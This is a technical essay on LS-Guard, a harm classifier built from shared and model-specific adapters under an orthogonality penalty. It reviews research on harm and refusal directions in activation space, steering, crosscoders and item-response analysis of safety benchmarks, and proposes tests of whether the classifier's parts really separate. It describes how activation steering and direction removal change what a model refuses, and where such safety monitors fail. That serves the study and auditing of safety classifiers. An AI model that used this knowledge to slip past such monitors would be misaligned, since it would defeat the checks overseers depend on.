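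$$g'\cdot Mr = (M^\top g')\cdot r .$$

The later reading therefore stays unchanged only if $r$ is perpendicular to $M^\top g'$. In the example, $M^\top g'$ is (1, 0.5), about 27 degrees from the general harm direction. Making $r$ orthogonal to general harm at one layer does not protect the later reading unless these two directions coincide.

The reading can change even if no layer converts the injected vector. Each layer in these models adds its output to the activations it receives, so the injected vector also carries forward unchanged. But the general harm vector differs from layer to layer, so a residual that is perpendicular to it at one layer may not be perpendicular to it at a later one.

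In a real network, the role of $M$ also depends on the prompt, because the layers are nonlinear. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) estimated which direction most promotes a given concept in different contexts. In early layers, a concept's best directions were nearly orthogonal across contexts, and for most models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 even in later layers. Any fixed direction is therefore unlikely to be safe for every prompt.

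Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) measured this kind of convergence directly in *Steering Awareness*. They used LoRA adapters to train Gemma 2 9B to report when someone had injected a vector for a concept, such as "London", into its activations. They then tracked the effects of injecting 18 concepts absent from training. The cosine between these effects and a common "detection" direction rose steadily from about 0.2 at the injection layer to about 0.75 at the last layer.

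Some of that rise follows from the definition, because the detection direction is the average effect of injections at the last layer. Fonseca Rivera and Africa avoided this problem in another test. They fitted one linear map with a constant term to predict the last-layer effect from the injected vector, then inserted the predicted effect directly at the last layer. The model reported an injection with probability 0.503, compared with 0.502 after a normal injection and 0.326 when they inserted the original vector at the last layer. A similar map fitted the model almost as well before fine-tuning, which suggests that training mostly redirected an existing route. LS-Guard's adapters could do the same to the routes in its frozen Llama model.

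### What the general vector leaves behind

Another possible explanation for Park and colleagues' results is that the residuals still contained some general harm. Their general vector is close to an average of the category vectors, and an average includes some of what is specific to each category.

Suppose there are only two categories, with vectors (1, 2) and (1, 0), and that true general harm is (1, 0). The average is (1, 1). Projecting it out of the two category vectors leaves (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The second category had no specific component, but its residual now points partly along general harm. Steering with that residual could make a harmless request look harmful solely because of its general-harm component.

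The two residuals in the example are exact opposites. Residuals always sum to zero when the general vector is the exact average of the category vectors. If later layers also responded linearly, some residuals could increase general harm only if others decreased it. Most of the residuals raised alignment, which suggests either that the response is nonlinear or that the general vector is not quite the average.

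The residuals probably still contain some general harm, because Park and colleagues estimated the general vector from a separate set of 100 pairs, and any error in that estimate leaves general harm in every residual. If the estimated direction were 20 degrees off, for example, removing it would leave 34 percent of the length of the true general harm vector. The size of the error is unknown because they repeated the experiments with new harmless prompts but not with new pairs for estimating the vectors. Random control directions would not reveal the error, since they contain almost no general harm.

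In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) give evidence that removing one harm direction can leave another that is also shared by many categories of harm. They trained probes for 55 narrow kinds of harm in Llama-3.1-8B, removed each probe's direction from the activations, and trained new probes. The new probes were still highly accurate and pointed mostly the same way as one another, with one direction accounting for at least 84 percent of their squared length at every layer.

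The second direction may not represent harm, though. Shah and colleagues compared every category with the same ten harmless prompts from Alpaca, so all 55 probes could have relied on features peculiar to those ten prompts. Park and colleagues' matched pairs are much less prone to this problem.

### Different directions with the same effect

Research on refusal also suggests that distinct directions can lead to the same behavior. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, of incomplete questions and of requests that treat the model as human. Most pairs of directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to orthogonal.

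They then steered three models toward refusal along each direction, using 200 prompts, half of which the unsteered models refused. In Gemma-2-9B, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92 percent on harmful prompts and at least 93 percent on harmless ones. The wording differed by direction. One direction, for instance, produced replies about the model not being human, and another produced short expressions of confusion.

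At such high rates the directions have little room to differ, but Joad and colleagues also report a broadly similar trade-off between the two kinds of refusal at weaker strengths. The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete questions, which had almost no effect in Qwen-7B. To explain the similarity, they broke the activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The 11 kinds of refusal shared a core of these features, while other features were specific to one or a few kinds. A model-specific component could likewise use its own directions but mostly activate the same features as the shared component.

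Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* that secondary directions learned by Llama 3.1 8B in safety training promote or suppress the dominant direction that predicts refusal.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) found no clear evidence that steering one behavior has smaller side effects on behaviors whose directions are closer to perpendicular. The study covered seven behaviors, such as flattery and refusal, in four models. Each of its 1,176 measurements steered one behavior and recorded the change in another. The correlation between the size of the cosine between two directions and the size of the side effect was 0.042, which is indistinguishable from zero. With signs included, the correlation was 0.290, so directions that point the same way tend to push behavior the same way.

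Most side effects were small, averaging less than 4 percentage points at every depth, and noise may have hidden a weak relationship between cosine and side-effect size. Even so, a small cosine would have been a poor predictor of which behaviors were safe from interference.

### A stricter definition of independence

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that orthogonal directions for refusal influence each other. When they deleted either direction of a pair from a model's activations, the activations in later layers aligned differently with the other direction.

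They therefore propose a stricter condition, which they call representational independence. Let $x^{(l)}$ be the activations at layer $l$ in a normal run, and $\tilde x^{(l)}_{\mu}$ the activations when direction $\mu$ is deleted at every layer. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at each of those layers,

$$\cos(x^{(l)},\lambda)=\cos(\tilde x^{(l)}_{\mu},\lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x^{(l)},\mu)=\cos(\tilde x^{(l)}_{\lambda},\mu).$$

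This condition, unlike the angle between two vectors, depends on what the network computes, so it covers nonlinear interactions and effects that build up over many layers. It also depends on the prompts. Wollschläger and colleagues checked it at the last token of 128 harmful instructions, so two directions that pass could still interact on other text.

The condition concerns only how strongly the activations express each direction, so two directions can satisfy it and still contribute to the same output. This is desirable in a safety classifier, because the shared and model-specific components must both influence one verdict. A developer needs to prevent either component from changing how the other works before their contributions are combined.

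Interventions can also create interactions that rarely occur in normal use. *Parasite Features* (2026) points out that two directions may influence each other while mechanisms in the model normally offset that influence. A vector 60 percent as long as the activations could easily overwhelm such a mechanism. Park and colleagues saw a weaker version of the same pattern at 20 percent, which is still a large intervention.

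### Would a penalty at every layer prevent this?

All these directions come from ordinary language models trained without an orthogonality penalty, and in the experiments on harm and refusal the researchers looked for them after training. The experiments therefore test what orthogonality implies, and LS-Guard might behave differently. A defender of the penalty could argue that a classifier trained with it at every layer would learn to keep its components separate throughout the network.

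*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) gives this reply some support. It reports that training a LoRA adapter to refuse harmful requests produced changes largely orthogonal to the model's own transformations, and that the model kept most of its general abilities. But like the adapters of Krishna and colleagues, this one separates safety from the rest of the model, rather than separating two components that both detect harm.

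The formula of the penalty also gives little reason for optimism, because it compares adapters only within a layer. Suppose that at two consecutive layers the shared adapter writes along (1, 0) and the model-specific adapter along (0, 1). The penalty is zero at both. At the second layer, the shared adapter may still read (0, 1), in which case it picks up what the model-specific adapter wrote at the first layer and writes it along (1, 0). The size of this interaction depends on the product

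$$A_c^{(2)}B_m^{(1)},$$

which combines weights from two layers and appears nowhere in the penalty. The frozen weights between the adapters can mix the signals as well, and the penalty doesn't constrain those at all.

Directly penalizing the interaction between directions looks more promising. Wollschläger and colleagues added a loss term for the change in cosine across layers when either direction is deleted, and found a pair of directions in Gemma 2 2B that barely affected each other. They chose directions in a frozen network, which is easier than training whole adapters, but their result shows that a developer can optimize for independence across layers.

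One could test whether Liang and Liao's penalty achieves any of this by training the classifier with and without the penalty, switching off the model-specific adapter at a single early layer, and measuring how much the shared adapter's output changes at later layers on the same text. If the reply is right, the change should be clearly smaller in the classifier trained with the penalty. The model-specific adapter's contribution at the early layer would have to be equally large in both classifiers, because the penalty can also shrink the adapters.

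## Comparisons across models: how much is specific to each

A model-specific component is useful only if the subject model has weaknesses of its own. If models differed only in how readily they comply with harmful requests in general, a different threshold for each would be enough. Researchers can check for model-specific weaknesses without examining any classifier, by giving many models the same prompts and comparing which ones each model fails on.

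### Where unsafe answers come from

Suppose researchers score each response 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The score of model $m$ on prompt $p$ in run $r$ is then

$$y_{pmr} = \mu + a_p + b_m + c_{pm} + e_{pmr} .$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall rate of unsafe answers, $a_p$ is the effect of the prompt, $b_m$ is the effect of the model, and $e_{pmr}$ is noise that changes from run to run. The prompt-by-model effect, $c_{pm}$, is how much more often model $m$ gives unsafe answers to prompt $p$ than the other terms predict. A model-specific component should capture this effect.

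*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) describes a suitable dataset, with responses from seven models to the same 6,000 prompts. Of 41,944 responses, 1,535 (3.7 percent) were harmful. At least one model failed on 509 of the prompts, but all seven failed on only 18.

These counts limit how large each term can be. Prompts that made at least one model fail made three of the seven fail on average, so failures cluster on the same prompts. However the 1,535 failures are spread over the 509 prompts, differences between prompts account for between about a third and two-thirds of the variance, and differences in the models' overall failure rates account for less than 5 percent. The rest, also roughly a third to two-thirds, is the prompt-by-model effect mixed with noise.

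Models in the same family may share some weaknesses. All three Gemma models failed on 43 prompts where no other model did, which the paper attributes to shared training data and methods. The Gemma models produced about 65 percent of all harmful responses, so a few such prompts would occur even without a shared weakness. But if families do share weaknesses, one component per family might work as well as one per model.

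The prompt's share also depends on how varied the prompts are. *RefusalBench* (2026), which ran biology research prompts several times on each model, attributes only 2.2 percent of the variance in refusals to the prompt. Its estimate of the variance between prompts, 0.405 on the log-odds scale, implies about 11 percent by the usual formula, 0.405/(0.405 + π²/3). Both figures are far below a third, but the prompts all came from one field and the study measured refusal rather than harm.

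### How noise passes for a weakness

If two identical models each have a 30 percent chance of failing on each of 100 prompts, we would expect a single run to show about 21 prompts where only the first fails (0.3 × 0.7 × 100) and another 21 where only the second fails. A researcher might report these as 42 model-specific weaknesses. But if both models were rerun on those 42 prompts, each would fail on about 13, regardless of which one had failed before.

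With one run for each prompt and model, $c_{pm}$ and $e_{pmr}$ always appear as a sum, so no analysis of those scores can separate them. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks that a language model grades, and uses three runs per combination. Differences between the runs give an estimate of the noise, and averaging the three runs cuts its variance to a third.

Setting a model's temperature to zero, so that it almost always picks the most likely next token, removes much of this noise but leaves the effect of wording. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Ye, Wen and Choi, 2026) tested five models this way. Repeating the original prompts five times produced no new unsafe answers in 370 cases. But of the requests that a model handled safely in their original wording, 5 to 13 percent got an unsafe answer in at least one other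 wording. An apparent weakness on some topic may therefore be a reaction to one phrasing, and a component that learned it would help little on other prompts. Finding broader weaknesses requires testing several wordings of each request.

Errors in judging add to the problem. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compares 12 versions of the instructions for a single judge model. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent across these versions. The size of this range varied between subject models, so differences caused by the judge can look like differences in the models' safety. Errors matter even more when harmful responses are rare. In the dataset of 6,000 prompts, wrongly marking 1 percent of the safe responses as harmful would add about 400 false failures, many of them on prompts where no other model failed.

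Scoring responses as 0 or 1 can also create a prompt-by-model effect. Suppose one model's odds of giving an unsafe answer are 7.4 times another's on every prompt. On a prompt where the stricter model fails 1 percent of the time, the other fails 7 percent, a gap of 6 points. On a prompt where the stricter model fails 50 percent of the time, the other fails 88 percent, a gap of 38 points. Under the equation above, this difference between the gaps would count as a prompt-by-model effect, even though neither model has its own weakness to particular prompts.

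### Factors that models have in common

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for analyzing exams, avoids this problem of scale. Its standard model gives the probability of a safe answer as

$$P_{pm} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k_p(\theta_m - d_p)}} ,$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's general safety, $d_p$ is the prompt's difficulty, and $k_p$ is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. When $k_p$ is positive, the model with the higher $\theta$ always has the better chance. A model-specific weakness would be a prompt on which a generally safer model reliably does worse than less safe ones.

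*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted this model to six safety benchmarks, with 29 to 82 language models on each. Ranking the language models by $\theta$ gave almost the same order as ranking them by their raw safety scores, with a correlation of at least 0.97. Both measures summarize performance over the whole benchmark, so they can miss model-specific weaknesses on individual prompts.

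Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, covered 192 models and eight benchmarks with 5,255 prompts. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47 percent of the variance in abilities, and three explained 77 percent. They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but they consider it firmly established only that there are at least two.

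Refusal strictness is a model's general readiness to refuse. Models that refused more harmful requests on two of the benchmarks also tended to refuse more harmless requests on a third, with absolute correlations of 0.67 to 0.77. A classifier could represent much of this difference between subject models with a threshold.

A broad tendency like this may also explain a result in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), where 58.8 percent of the random variance in safety scores came from models doing relatively better on some benchmarks than on others. A strict model would do well on a test of harmful requests and badly on a test of needless refusals, even if it had no narrow weakness. The analysis covered only five models, so the percentage is rough.

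The three factors describe performance on whole benchmarks, but models with the same abilities can still fail on different prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models that they could not tell apart on any benchmark with a 40-prompt test. The models in a typical pair still got different results on 1,052 prompts, about a fifth of the total. Random variation could explain this without any model-specific behavior, since two identical models that each passed every prompt with a probability of 88 percent would disagree just as often (2 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.21).

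A repeat test is better evidence. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected new responses from 16 hosted models to 500 selected prompts, and matched each set to the earlier responses it most resembled. Two of the 16 seemed to be the same model under different names, and the method correctly did not separate them. It identified 13 of the 14 distinct models, which would be very unlikely if the models differed only by noise. But differences in overall ability may have helped with the matching, and the benchmarks also cover truthfulness and needless refusals, so a lasting pattern isn't necessarily a weakness to harmful requests.

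Noise varied greatly with the scoring method. The typical model's results differed from its earlier ones on 2.8 percent of prompts in one benchmark and 25 percent in another. One hosted model's results also changed on 33.6 percent of the questions in a truthfulness test within two months, while ordinary variation would explain only about 2 percent. If a subject model changes that much, a component trained on its old responses may no longer fit it.

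Models probably have lasting differences beyond overall strictness, but it is unclear how much of the variation in unsafe answers these differences explain after accounting for noise, wording and judging errors. Models also seem to have much in common, since three models' rankings of harm categories agreed closely in the steering experiments.

### How a crosscoder labels features

Researchers can also look for shared and exclusive features in two models by training a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder represents a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary note from Anthropic, introduced crosscoders.

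The crosscoder trains one dictionary on the activations of two models that process the same text. It computes a single list of feature strengths $f_j$, most of which are zero, and uses them to reconstruct both models' activations. Leaving out constants, the reconstructions are

$$h^A \approx \sum_j f_j\,d_j^A, \qquad h^B \approx \sum_j f_j\,d_j^B .$$

Each feature $j$ has one direction for model A, $d_j^A$, and another for model B, $d_j^B$. If the two directions are about equally long, researchers label the feature shared. If $d_j^B$ is close to zero, the feature helps reconstruct only A's activations, and they label it exclusive to A.

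### When the loss creates exclusive features

Whether a direction shrinks to zero depends on the training loss as well as on the models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the original loss often makes shared features look exclusive. To keep few features active, that loss includes an L1 penalty, which for each feature is proportional to

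$$f_j\left(\|d_j^A\| + \|d_j^B\|\right) .$$

The penalty can wrongly shrink a short direction to zero. Suppose a feature's true length is 1 in model A and 0.2 in model B, and the loss for each model is the squared error plus half the length of the learned direction. The learned length that minimizes the loss is 0.25 below the true length, or zero if that would be negative. The feature therefore gets length 0.75 in A and 0 in B, so it looks exclusive to A even though B has it too.

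The loss can also split a shared feature in two. If a feature has strength 1 and length 1 in both models, representing it once incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Representing it as two exclusive features, one for each model, reconstructs the activations equally well and also incurs a penalty of 2, so the loss is the same either way. LS-Guard's orthogonality penalty has the same flaw, which is why it misses the duplicate in the self-harm example.

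Minder and colleagues' remedy is BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text and doesn't penalize length. Splitting a shared feature into two exclusive copies then uses up two of the limited places instead of one. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adopts BatchTopK for this reason.

To check the labels, Minder and colleagues took the direction of each feature labeled exclusive to one model and found the multiple of it that best fit each model's activations. The ratio of the two multiples is near 0 if the feature is truly exclusive and near 1 if it is equally present in both models. The table shows the share of exclusive labels they counted as false because the ratio exceeded 0.6.

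| Models compared | Labeled exclusive, L1 | False, L1 | Labeled exclusive, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after further reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

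BatchTopK made no errors in the last two comparisons because it labeled nothing as exclusive. But it also did better when Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 most exclusive-looking Gemma features from each crosscoder. BatchTopK had 301 features with a ratio below 0.2, while the original loss had 13.

The ratio still relies on the crosscoder's feature strengths, so the researchers also tested how the features affect model output. They added selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer the output came to the chat model's normal output. Near the start of a response, the half of the BatchTopK features that looked more exclusive closed 50 percent of the gap, and the other half closed 6 percent. With the original loss, the half that looked more exclusive did no better than the other half.

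The original crosscoder's features fell into three clear groups by relative length: base-only, shared and chat-only. Most of the chat-only group turned out to be an artifact of the loss. The separate clusters in Liang and Liao's plot of LS-Guard's adapters may also be an artifact of the loss used to train them.

Clear groups may also be less common when the models are not versions of each other. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found no clear division into three groups when comparing a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one. This matters for LS-Guard because most of its subject models come from different developers.

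### When the architecture reserves the space

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved part of the dictionary for each model. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, they reserved 5 percent of the 131,072 features for each model and used the other 90 percent for both. Features reserved for Llama cannot contribute to reconstructing Qwen's activations. On synthetic data with known concepts, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, but it generally produced more false exclusive features too.

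These labels resemble those in a two-part safety classifier, because a feature's place in the architecture determines whether it counts as exclusive. About 6,550 features per model get the exclusive label, regardless of how many real differences there are. Similarly, each of LS-Guard's model-specific adapters has rank 16 at every layer, regardless of how many weaknesses are unique to its subject model.

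Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore checked the labels without using the crosscoder's loss. They trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate each feature's direction. They then steered both models and had a language model rate how similar the effects were. Features from the reserved parts were more likely to have clearly different effects than features that looked exclusive in an ordinary crosscoder, while shared features scored about the same in both designs. The check isn't conclusive, since a poor translation could also make a feature look exclusive.

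One feature that passed the check makes Qwen repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives, and it appeared in all five training runs, which varied the random seed and the size of the reserved parts. A feature for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in four, and narrower political features appeared in only two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken also report that most features in the reserved parts did not correspond to meaningful differences in behavior, so they recommend the method only for finding candidates to test further. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues observed in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive features tend to be active often and to mix several meanings, which can make the candidates hard to interpret.

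A developer can also test whether content is in a reserved part only because there was room for it. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) describes 48 crosscoders, some of which add a penalty for using the reserved features. The penalty should move content to the shared part unless it has to be exclusive. A similar penalty on the outputs of LS-Guard's model-specific adapters could show how much of their content the shared adapter can take over.

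Minder and colleagues' ratio suggests another check for LS-Guard that doesn't depend on the orthogonality penalty. A developer could run two model-specific adapters on the same responses and use regression to predict one adapter's output from the other's. This would reveal a duplicate even if the two adapters' outputs lie in perpendicular directions. As with a probe, the developer would need to run the same test on adapters with random weights for comparison.

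## How to read and test the parts of a trained classifier

The amount of evidence needed to label features "shared" or "model-specific" depends on how the labels will be used. An operator who only wants to block unsafe text can ignore the labels. But telling a customer that a message was blocked because of "a weakness of this model" requires much more evidence than perpendicular weights.

### Three uses of a component label

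Only the accuracy of the whole classifier matters for predicting unsafe content. The operator should measure it on new data, including data in which the subject models give unsafe responses more or less often than before. If two adapters hold the same features, the duplication only wastes some memory.

Replacing one adapter when its subject model changes, as Liang and Liao propose, is more demanding. LS-Guard never uses Claude's adapter on Mistral's responses, so replacing Claude's adapter cannot change any verdict on Mistral as long as the shared adapter stays frozen. But the new adapter may be worse than one trained together with the others. A developer can test this by training it with everything else frozen and comparing the result with a fully retrained classifier and with the shared adapter alone. If the new adapter needs many labeled responses, that suggests the old one held features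 of harm that the shared adapter lacks.

Explaining a decision as "general harm" or "this model's weakness" needs the strongest evidence. Switching off one adapter to see how the verdict changes is the obvious test, but the result can depend on which other adapters are on. Suppose the log-odds that a message is unsafe are −1 with neither adapter on, 2 with either one alone and 3 with both. Switching off the model-specific adapter when both are on lowers the log-odds by only 1, but switching it on by itself raises them by 3. Averaging the two figures attributes half of the total change to each adapter, so the explanation would attribute half of the verdict to the subject model's weakness. Yet one would expect this pattern if both adapters had simply learned the same feature of self-harm requests.

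### Seven tests

The swap, probing and erasure tests work on a finished classifier. The other four require training more classifiers.

| Test and procedure | Result that supports separation | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| **Swap matrix:** run every subject model's responses through every model-specific adapter | Each adapter helps its own model and gives the others little help | A threshold or a writing style can look like a weakness |
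| **Leaving one model out:** train without one subject model, then test the shared adapter alone on it | The shared adapter beats an ordinary adapter trained on the same data | All the sampled models may share a quirk |
| **Cross-probing:** train new probes for harm and for subject model on each adapter's output | Each adapter reveals its own factor, and the other factor no better than a suitable baseline | The verdict may not use what a probe finds |
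| **Erasure:** remove the other factor from an adapter's output and retest | The adapter still does its own job | Nonlinear traces survive, and later layers can rebuild the information |
| **New seeds:** retrain several times and compare subspaces | Shared adapters from different runs resemble each other more than they resemble model-specific ones | A flaw in the data recurs in every run |
| **Shuffled labels:** randomize which subject model each exchange belongs to, then retrain | The advantage of using a model's own adapter disappears | Shuffling also removes any benefit from recognizing style |
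| **Penalty on and off:** retrain without the penalty, with the same adapters and data | The penalty improves the swap and probing results as well as the angles | The penalty may work by shrinking the adapters |

The tests that matter most for replacing an adapter are leaving models out and the trial replacement. An explanation of individual decisions should pass all seven tests, because each test can miss a different kind of error in the labels.

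### A swap matrix for three models

In the CARE experiments, Karlekar and colleagues summarized each swap test as the accuracy lost with the wrong residual. With several subject models, it is better to keep the result for each combination than to average the results immediately.

The next two tables show invented accuracies, in percent, for three subject models, A, B and C, with equal numbers of safe and unsafe responses from each. The shared adapter is on throughout. In the classifier below, the adapters are specific.

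| Responses from | A's adapter | B's adapter | C's adapter | No model-specific adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 81 | 80 | 84 |
| B | 79 | 90 | 82 | 83 |
| C | 80 | 78 | 91 | 82 |

In this other invented classifier, the adapters are interchangeable detectors of harm.

| Responses from | A's adapter | B's adapter | C's adapter | No model-specific adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91 | 90 | 90 | 83 |
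| B | 90 | 91 | 89 | 84 |
| C | 90 | 91 | 91 | 82 |

Both classifiers average 91 percent with the correct adapter and 83 percent without one, so an experiment that only removes adapters would show the same 8-point loss for both. Swapping in the wrong adapters distinguishes them, because the average falls by 11 points, to 80 percent, in the specific classifier but by only 1 point, to 90 percent, in the interchangeable one. In the interchangeable classifier, a wrong adapter supplies 7 of the 8 points that the correct one adds, so it would be a mistake to call model A's adapter "model A's weaknesses."

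The last column is needed because accuracy could also stay nearly the same after a swap if the adapters do nothing. With 500 responses per model, each accuracy has a standard error of 1 to 2 points, so a one-point difference between two cells is weak evidence of a real difference.

An adapter can have an advantage on its own subject model without having learned features specific to that model. For example, it may only shift the decision threshold to suit the model. Such a shift changes accuracy but not AUROC, because it doesn't change the order of the scores. If the advantage on the diagonal disappears when the cells show AUROC instead of accuracy, the adapters were mostly shifting thresholds.

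To check whether the adapter's advantage comes from writing style, a developer can have a single other language model rewrite all the responses and then repeat the test. Someone has to check that the rewriting hasn't softened the harmful responses. If the remaining advantage is largest on prompts where the subject model fails more often than the others in repeated runs, that would be good evidence that the adapter has captured the subject model's real weaknesses.

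### Leaving out a subject model

With six subject models, a developer would train LS-Guard six times, leaving out a different model each time. The CARE experiments test on unseen demographic groups in a similar way, using only the shared direction because a new group has no residual.

The developer should compare the pair of adapters with a single ordinary adapter of the same total rank, trained on the same five models. If the single adapter transfers equally well, splitting the classifier has not made the general features any more general. The developer should also omit close relatives of the held-out model from the training set, because a classifier trained on one version of Gemma will probably do well on the next even if it has learned nothing about harm in general.

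### Probing and erasing in both directions

An adapter can have a low leakage score because it excludes unwanted information or because it encodes nothing useful. *TraceDiffusion* (2026), which describes a system for generating traceable images from private data, therefore sets two requirements for each encoder. The identity encoder must be close to chance at predicting a person's attributes, and it must find another image of the same person at least 20 percent of the time. A collapsed encoder would meet the first requirement but fail the second. Collapse is a real risk, since gradient reversal, the usual adversarial method, destroyed the identity signal at every encoder size tested.

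The attribute encoder has a different baseline. Attributes alone identify the right person 20.5 percent of the time, so *TraceDiffusion* requires the encoder to score below that, rather than zero. Safety classifiers need a similar baseline. Suppose 70 percent of Mistral's responses and 10 percent of Claude's are unsafe, with equal numbers of responses from each. Someone who knows only whether a response is unsafe can correctly guess which model wrote it 80 percent of the time. A shared adapter that encoded only whether a response is unsafe would therefore seem to leak a lot of information about which model wrote it if the auditor used a baseline of 50 percent. Balancing the data so that both models have the same proportion of unsafe responses brings the baseline back to 50 percent.

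*Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) includes another useful control in its audit, which probes the shared code and the two codes joined together as well as the private code. If a probe can't recover a factor even from the joined codes, a low score on either code alone isn't evidence of separation, because the network may have discarded the factor or the probe may be too weak.

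Leakage can also depend on the size of the representation. *Aligned, yet distinct* (2026) measures leakage in both directions between the shared and private parts of image and text representations, at several dimensions. Several of the methods it compares leaked much more private information into the shared part at dimension 16 and above. Adapters that separate features well at a low rank may not do so at a higher one, so an audit should use the rank that the developer will deploy.

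To run the erasure test on Claude's adapter, an auditor can estimate a general harm direction from the other models' responses, remove it from the adapter's output at every layer, and rerun Claude's row of the swap matrix. Using other models' responses makes the auditor less likely to accidentally erase Claude's own weaknesses. If the adapter keeps its advantage over the other adapters, the advantage doesn't depend on that direction. As a control, the auditor can remove the same number of random directions.

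### Retraining with new seeds

The penalty pushes every pair of adapters within a run apart, so low overlap between them is expected. Comparing adapters from different runs is more informative because nothing pushes those adapters apart. The comparison is fair because every run starts from the same frozen model.

Suppose the shared adapters from two runs overlap by 20 percent, far above the 0.4 percent for random subspaces. If the shared adapter from one run also overlaps by 18 percent with Mistral's adapter from the other, much of the same content has moved between the parts, and whether it is labeled shared depends on the seed. Low overlap is less conclusive, so the auditor should also check whether one adapter's output predicts the other's.

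A split that recurs across seeds could still be wrong, because every run may pick up the same flaw in the data, such as the final punctuation in AdvBench. Runs can also agree because of biases in the training method, even when the identifiability conditions for a unique solution don't hold.

### Retraining with shuffled labels

A developer can shuffle the subject-model labels among the safe exchanges and, separately, among the unsafe ones. Each adapter then trains on responses from a random mix of models, with the same share of unsafe responses as before. The adapter labeled "Mistral" can still use Mistral's overall rate of unsafe responses when classifying real Mistral responses, but it has no other information specific to Mistral. The drop in accuracy from the original classifier measures how much the real labels added beyond that rate.

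The penalty would push the shuffled adapters apart just as it does the real ones, so a plot of their parameters would probably still show separate clusters.

The closest precedent is the CARE experiment in which Karlekar and colleagues randomized the environment labels. They compared the learned directions as well as measuring accuracy. The similarities in the table are cosines between directions learned with true labels and those learned with random labels. The accuracies are for data with the usual correlation reversed.

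| | Ministral-3B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of shared directions | 0.868 | 0.978 |
| Similarity of residuals | 0.243 | 0.742 |
| Accuracy with residual, true labels | 5.2% | 83.5% |
| Accuracy with residual, random labels | 5.1% | 77.6% |

In Ministral-3B, the residuals changed almost completely while accuracy stayed the same. An auditor who checked only accuracy or only the shared direction would have missed this change. In GPT-2, the residuals stayed fairly similar after the labels had lost all meaning, so a good part of their content can't have come from the environments. The matched random seeds may explain some of the similarity.

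### Switching off the penalty

For a fair comparison, the versions with and without the penalty need the same adapters, data, seeds and joint training. Liang and Liao describe the overlapping adapters in their plot both as trained "in isolation" on different models' data and as a variant without the two regularizers. If they trained those adapters separately, the versions in the plot differ in whether they were trained jointly as well as in whether they used the penalty.

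*Collaboration through Diversity and Specialization via Orthogonality for Improved LoRA-based MoE* (2026) comes closer to the right test. It reports the mean squared cosine between the adapters' outputs with and without a penalty on those outputs. It also shows that the outputs overlap heavily in HydraLoRA, an earlier method. Output angles are more relevant than parameter plots, but they can't replace the probes and swaps.

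The developer should also compare each layer separately. In Kim's mixture-of-experts model, the activations overlapped roughly 3,000 to 5,600 times as much as the weights in the first four layers, but only about 300 to 450 times as much in the last two. An average across the network would hide that difference. The comparison should also include a version in which ordinary weight decay makes the adapters equally small.

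### Training for separation more directly

LS-Guard already collects responses from different models to the same queries, and a developer who wants separation can use them to train for it. Suppose Mistral and Qwen both give working instructions for a bomb and Claude refuses. A contrastive loss could pull the shared adapter's outputs for the Mistral and Qwen responses together and push both away from its output for Claude's refusal. Since the query is the same in all three exchanges, the adapter can't satisfy this loss by encoding the query alone, as it could with a term that only pulled outputs together.

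Such a loss needs queries on which the models disagree, and these may be scarce. In the dataset of 6,000 prompts and seven models, only 491 prompts drew harmful responses from some models but not all. Farzam and colleagues give a formula for how many examples are enough to include every value of each factor at least once. If there are 20 weaknesses and fewer categories of harm, and the rarest weakness or category occurs in 0.5 percent of prompts, about 1,340 prompts are enough for a 95 percent chance of seeing every one. But one example is far too few to learn from, so a developer would probably have to write prompts for the rare weaknesses deliberately.

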